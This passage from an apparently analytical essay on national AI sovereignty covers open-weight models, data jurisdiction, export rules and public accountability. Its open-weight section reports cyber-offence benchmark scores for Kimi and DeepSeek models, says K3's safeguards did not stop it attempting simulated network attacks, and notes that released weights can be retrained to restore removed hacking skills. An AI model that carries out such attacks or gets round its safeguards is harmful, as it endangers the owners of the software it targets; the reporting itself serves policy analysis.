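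People who put adoption first worry more about countries that can't afford a data centre. Masoud thinks financing often decides whose technology a poorer country uses. He wants the US International Development Finance Corporation to pay for data centres and reliable electricity where commercial investors see too much risk. The corporation had about $43.4 billion at stake in projects by 2025.

### Open-weight models

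A developer can't take back a model's weights once someone has downloaded them. A government with its own copy doesn't need anyone's promise of access, but attackers can keep their copies too. People who put sovereignty first therefore tend to welcome open-weight models, while people who put capability leadership first fear that the models will help rivals and criminals.

Open weights can also win a country influence. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. These figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they overstate Chinese models' share of the whole market. Masoud cites a broader RAND study, in which Chinese models' share of worldwide use rose from about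 3% to 13% after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek gained most in developing countries and countries with closer ties to China.

Beijing can't switch off open-weight Chinese models, but users will want newer versions. Leicht doubts that Chinese labs will keep publishing weights once other countries rely on them. Open weights can also come with conditions. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes commercial obligations in Moonshot's licence for some companies that sell access to K3 as a service.

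The American export programme excludes open-weight models from Chinese developers, even if an American company runs them. It can include a French or Korean open-weight model if an American-owned company deploys and supports it. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, so a buyer who wants it will have to look outside the programme.

Moonshot tried to make that model less useful to attackers before releasing its weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's hacking ability had risen steadily during training. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

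Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for four models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
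|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removals doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. Without them, the model scored 57 points higher than K3, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the rest may come from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

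Constantin reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do. On this test it succeeded. Without the removals, Kimi would have beaten DeepSeek's model by about five points, but the released version scored about five points lower. An attacker can still download DeepSeek's model instead, so one company's restraint achieves little unless its competitors also hold back.

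Removing the material is still a more promising approach than teaching a model to refuse. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But anyone with K3.1 Pro's weights can try to restore the missing skill with further training. Moonshot can't change copies that people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic could add a new filter to Fable for every customer at once.

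Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, for example by checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws, so the removals also make Kimi slightly less useful for defence to a country that keeps it as its reserve model. That seems a reasonable trade-off for making attacks a little harder, but supporters of sovereignty and of safety could fairly disagree about it.

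### Whose law applies

Many governments require companies to store sensitive data inside the country, but other governments may still have authority over the company that holds it. The CLOUD Act, an American law from 2018, lets American authorities use a warrant or another American legal order to compel companies based in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. Chatham House finds growing concern about the law even among American allies, and cites a Canadian government white paper from November 2025 which warned that foreign legal claims on data stored in Canada put the country's data sovereignty at risk.

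Suppose a Toronto hospital keeps its records in a local data centre run by an American company. Canadian judges have authority over the building, but an American judge can give orders to the company, whose engineers may be able to copy the records from Seattle. The hospital could encrypt the records and keep the only key, so that the company had nothing readable to hand over. This works well for storage but less well for AI, because a model usually needs the readable text to summarise a patient's history.

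A Canadian company could run the data centre instead, but it would probably still need American chips, and American export rules apply to those wherever they go. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the November rule requires data centres to check whether their customers have direct or indirect owners from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur with Malaysian owners and staff may therefore have to turn away a Chinese customer whom Malaysian law would let it serve.

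Switching to a Chinese provider would expose customers to the Chinese government instead of the American one, since Chinese law requires companies that store data in China to give the state access. Competition policy won't solve the problem either. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's practices limit competition in cloud computing. If the Commission makes it easier to leave a provider, customers will get better prices, but American courts will still have authority over the customers who stay.

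Governments have more control over their own purchases. In November 2025, President Macron called for public contracts to give preference to European suppliers. CSET quotes his complaint that the EU is the only place with "a non-European preference de facto". Leicht would support national champions only in ways that don't discriminate against imports.

The US export programme allows a foreign company to supply the main hardware or a closed model only in exceptional cases, and only in that company's home country. The French company Mistral, for example, could supply a closed model for an American package in France but not in Morocco.

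People who put geopolitical position first would want middle powers to buy AI together. The Stanford memo considers a "third stack" of open-weight models and hardware from several countries, and says it could work only if members agreed on procurement standards and pooled their purchasing power. Washington might see this as a threat and offer some members separate deals. Each member would have to choose between taking a good deal now and staying to help build a stronger group, and countries with the most to offer the United States would be most tempted to leave.

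### Who answers to the public

Citizens have the most obvious stake in AI sovereignty when foreign companies have little reason to serve them well. Chatham House lists several public projects for smaller languages. Spain's Alia works in Catalan, Valencian, Galician and Basque, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI covers local languages, and Singapore's SEA-LION serves Southeast Asia as a whole. Switzerland designed its Apertus model to be fully open so outsiders can examine it.

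Openness also matters when a government makes decisions with AI. Suppose an office uses a model to help decide who gets a disability benefit, and a woman appeals after losing hers. If the office rented a closed model, the supplier may have changed it since the decision, and then nobody could rerun her case on the same version. With an open-weight model, the office can keep the exact version it used and let the court's expert examine it. The model can be foreign, but the office has to keep proper records whichever model it uses.

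Domestic control can also make a government less accountable. Chatham House warns that states can use sovereign AI to automate repression and surveillance. According to Masoud, some countries have followed China by keeping data within their borders under rules that favour state oversight and national champions, and by building access for the security services into telecommunications networks. Many of these governments wanted Chinese systems and rules and weren't simply pressured into adopting them. Storing a local journalist's notes in such a country makes them harder for American investigators to get but easier for her own police, whom she may have more reason to fear.

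Importing AI from a democracy doesn't prevent this. OpenAI promotes its partnerships with foreign governments as a way to build on "democratic AI rails", but Chatham House points out that the first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies.

People who put capability leadership or geopolitical position first can easily overlook the public, because they think mostly about other states. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, William Kimmitt, the American official in charge of the export programme, wants the world's AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values". Companies that apply must describe how they will protect privacy. But the criteria for choosing packages concern the programme's rules and aims, national security and cybersecurity, and none covers what a foreign government might do to its own people with the technology. The announcement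 of the Qatar deal mentions checks on customers and America's trade surplus, but no limits on how Qatar may use AI on its residents.

Masoud would make American development finance conditional on transparency, privacy protections and independent audits. A government that wants AI for surveillance could refuse these conditions and borrow from China instead. The conditions would work best where officials want to be accountable but lack money, and they would at least keep American public funds out of the worst projects.

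Supporters of adoption think about the public mainly as workers and users. Their preferred remedy for job losses is Danish-style retraining and income support, which depends on the state knowing who has lost a job. The Stanford memo lists job losses in the informal economy among the risks that poorer countries take most seriously. Street traders and casual labourers have no registered employer and usually can't claim unemployment benefit, so the Danish model would offer them little help.

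### New Delhi and Geneva

Countries with little to offer Washington can at least raise these matters at international meetings. CSET describes the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, as the first large global AI event in the Global South to discuss regulation, safety and inclusive development. India set up a working group on widening access to AI resources and another on safe and trusted AI. India had a direct interest in access because it wants "tech sovereignty" but still depends on American chips and cloud companies.

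The order to Anthropic came four months later, and nothing from New Delhi prevented it. The next opportunity was the first meeting of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly had scheduled for July in Geneva. The Assembly's August 2025 resolution put human rights, human oversight, open models and the effects of AI on culture and language on the agenda. It left out military uses and gave the meeting no power to require a government to keep supplying a model or a company to publish one.
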